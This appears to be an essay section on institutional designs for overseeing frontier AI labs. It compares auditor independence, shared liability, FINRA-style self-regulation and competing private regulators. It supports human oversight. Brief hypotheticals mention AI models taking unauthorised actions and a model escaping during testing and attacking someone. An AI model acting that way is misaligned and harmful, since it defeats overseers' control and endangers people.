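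The best evidence on inspectors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. In the experiment, a random half of 473 factories instead got auditors who were assigned by lottery and paid from a central fund, and engineers repeated some of the measurements (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). These auditors were 80% less likely to report wrongly that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show whether the lottery, the fund or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. The auditors came from the same trade as before, so choosing better people can't explain the gain.

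### How frontier AI measures up

Frontier AI labs share some of the risk that led to INPO's creation, because a disaster at one lab could hurt them all. But King and Lenox point out that reactor owners faced little competition, because government regulated their business. A utility therefore lost nothing by teaching another how to avoid an accident, whereas an AI lab may lose customers by teaching a rival how to release a model more quickly and safely. INPO has the same problem with new reactor companies, which want confidentiality agreements before they will discuss their designs.

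A law could strengthen the common interest by making labs pay for one another's accidents, as reactor owners must. Suppose five labs split the cost of any accident equally, and the most careless has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Its carelessness costs each rival $20 million a year on average, which gives the rivals good reason to want it inspected. But the careless lab pays for only a fifth of the damage it causes, so it has less reason to be careful than a lab that had to pay for all of it and could. Shared liability therefore needs to be combined with strict inspection.

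Outside penalties for AI companies exist but are light. The maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53 is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company subject to all of the law's requirements. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover. No insurer yet has the power over AI labs that nuclear insurers have over reactor operators, and the SAFA plan includes no penalties.

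Inspectors also depend on the companies they inspect. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies now grant access to their models at their discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of this one, much like a Gujarat auditor hoping to be hired again.

Measurement is the weakest condition. Tests stop being informative once most models score near the top, published results seldom include estimates of uncertainty, and a certified model may change the following week. Catastrophes that have not happened can't be counted, so the nuclear industry counts events that could have led to something worse, and INPO aims to halve the most consequential of these over ten years. AI labs could count unauthorised actions by their models in the same way, if they agreed on what to count. They need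 to move faster than INPO, whose stations only began reporting the same data about three years ago, more than four decades after it was founded.

### Designs for an AI oversight body

The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) favour voluntary AI standards in *Taking Standards Seriously*, but they concede that such standards are not binding and that industry can capture the process. They think good design can limit both problems. Three proposals go further, and each is strong where another is weak.

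Nguyen and colleagues propose three separate organisations. One would define "safe" and "tested" without taking money from AI companies. The companies would instead fund shared testing tools through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which already runs common benchmarks. A third organisation, with separate funding, would carry out evaluations. This design does most for independence, and the Gujarat experiment supports its main idea, that people who set or check a standard shouldn't depend on money from those it covers. Independence also needs monitoring over time, because public directors may later acquire interests in the industry, a problem Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift".

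The main objection to neutral funding is that it can run out. FINRA collects its fees whatever Congress thinks of it, but an administration that disliked a publicly funded AI standards writer could cut its budget. The work also needs people whom the labs pay very well. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a blog post attacking Hassabis's plan, argues that the public can hire them if it pays enough. Britain has shown that this is possible on some scale with its AI Security Institute, which spends about £66 million of public money a year. A separate evaluator would still need a law giving it access to every lab's models, and its knowledge of the unreleased ones would make it a prime target for spies.

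Thomas, whose Lawfare article brought the FINRA model into the AI debate in April, would have the companies regulate one another under a federal statute. The Frontier Model Forum would become the self-regulatory body. Congress would create an agency to supervise it and require companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join. Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board alongside independent directors, and lab employees would help write the audit rules. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the developer and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The agency could overrule the Forum and might be able to sue if the Forum did nothing.

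This design does best on outside punishment. It also addresses the labs' complaint that a careful company loses to a careless one, because every lab would face the same rule. An agency that actually used its power would give the members the antitrust protection that SAFA lacks. Thomas admits that industry may capture the body but thinks a dozen members are easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000.

Tuch's table is evidence against this approach, because FINRA has a statute, compulsory membership and an agency above it, and it still rarely disciplined its most powerful members. An AI body would have no small members to be strict with, so its inspectors would deal only with the equivalent of investment bankers. The Forum would also have to punish the members it now represents, and the offshore oil commission thought one body shouldn't do both. Thomas proposes independent directors and protection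 for whistleblowers. An agency with its own testers would probably help more, because it could find problems the Forum had missed without waiting for reports.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead proposed competition between private regulators. The government would license several, and each company would have to choose one but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and testing methods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapts the idea to the United States by making it optional. A lab that joined would be audited yearly and, in return, protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. It would remain liable if it had been reckless or deceitful, or if its own model escaped during testing and attacked somebody.

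Ball's proposal would also make members suffer from one another's failures. If a private regulator were negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and every lab under it would lose its legal protection. A careful lab would therefore avoid a regulator known for accepting careless labs. Whether this works depends on how the savings from choosing a lax regulator compare with the added risk of losing protection. Suppose the protection is worth $200 million a year to a lab, and a strict regulator costs $20 million a year more than a lax one. The lab comes out ahead with the lax regulator unless that choice raises the yearly chance of losing a year's protection by more than ten percentage points. The added risk would rarely be that large if the government revoked licences only after disasters.

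If all the leading labs chose the same regulator, revoking that regulator's licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits, and a government might well be unwilling to do it. Thomas points to the opposite problem with small regulators for special markets, whose few members would put little pressure on one another. Protecting certified labs from lawsuits also weakens an existing punishment, because victims of misuse could no longer sue a certified lab for mere carelessness. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage.

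Competition between private inspectors can improve quality when the customer wants to know the truth, as a cloth merchant did. Here the customer is the lab, which wants a certificate. The government would have to tell a good regulator from a merely cheap one, and Thomas argues that checking the regulators' results would require it to develop and run its own tests. The licensing agency would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to buy from the market.
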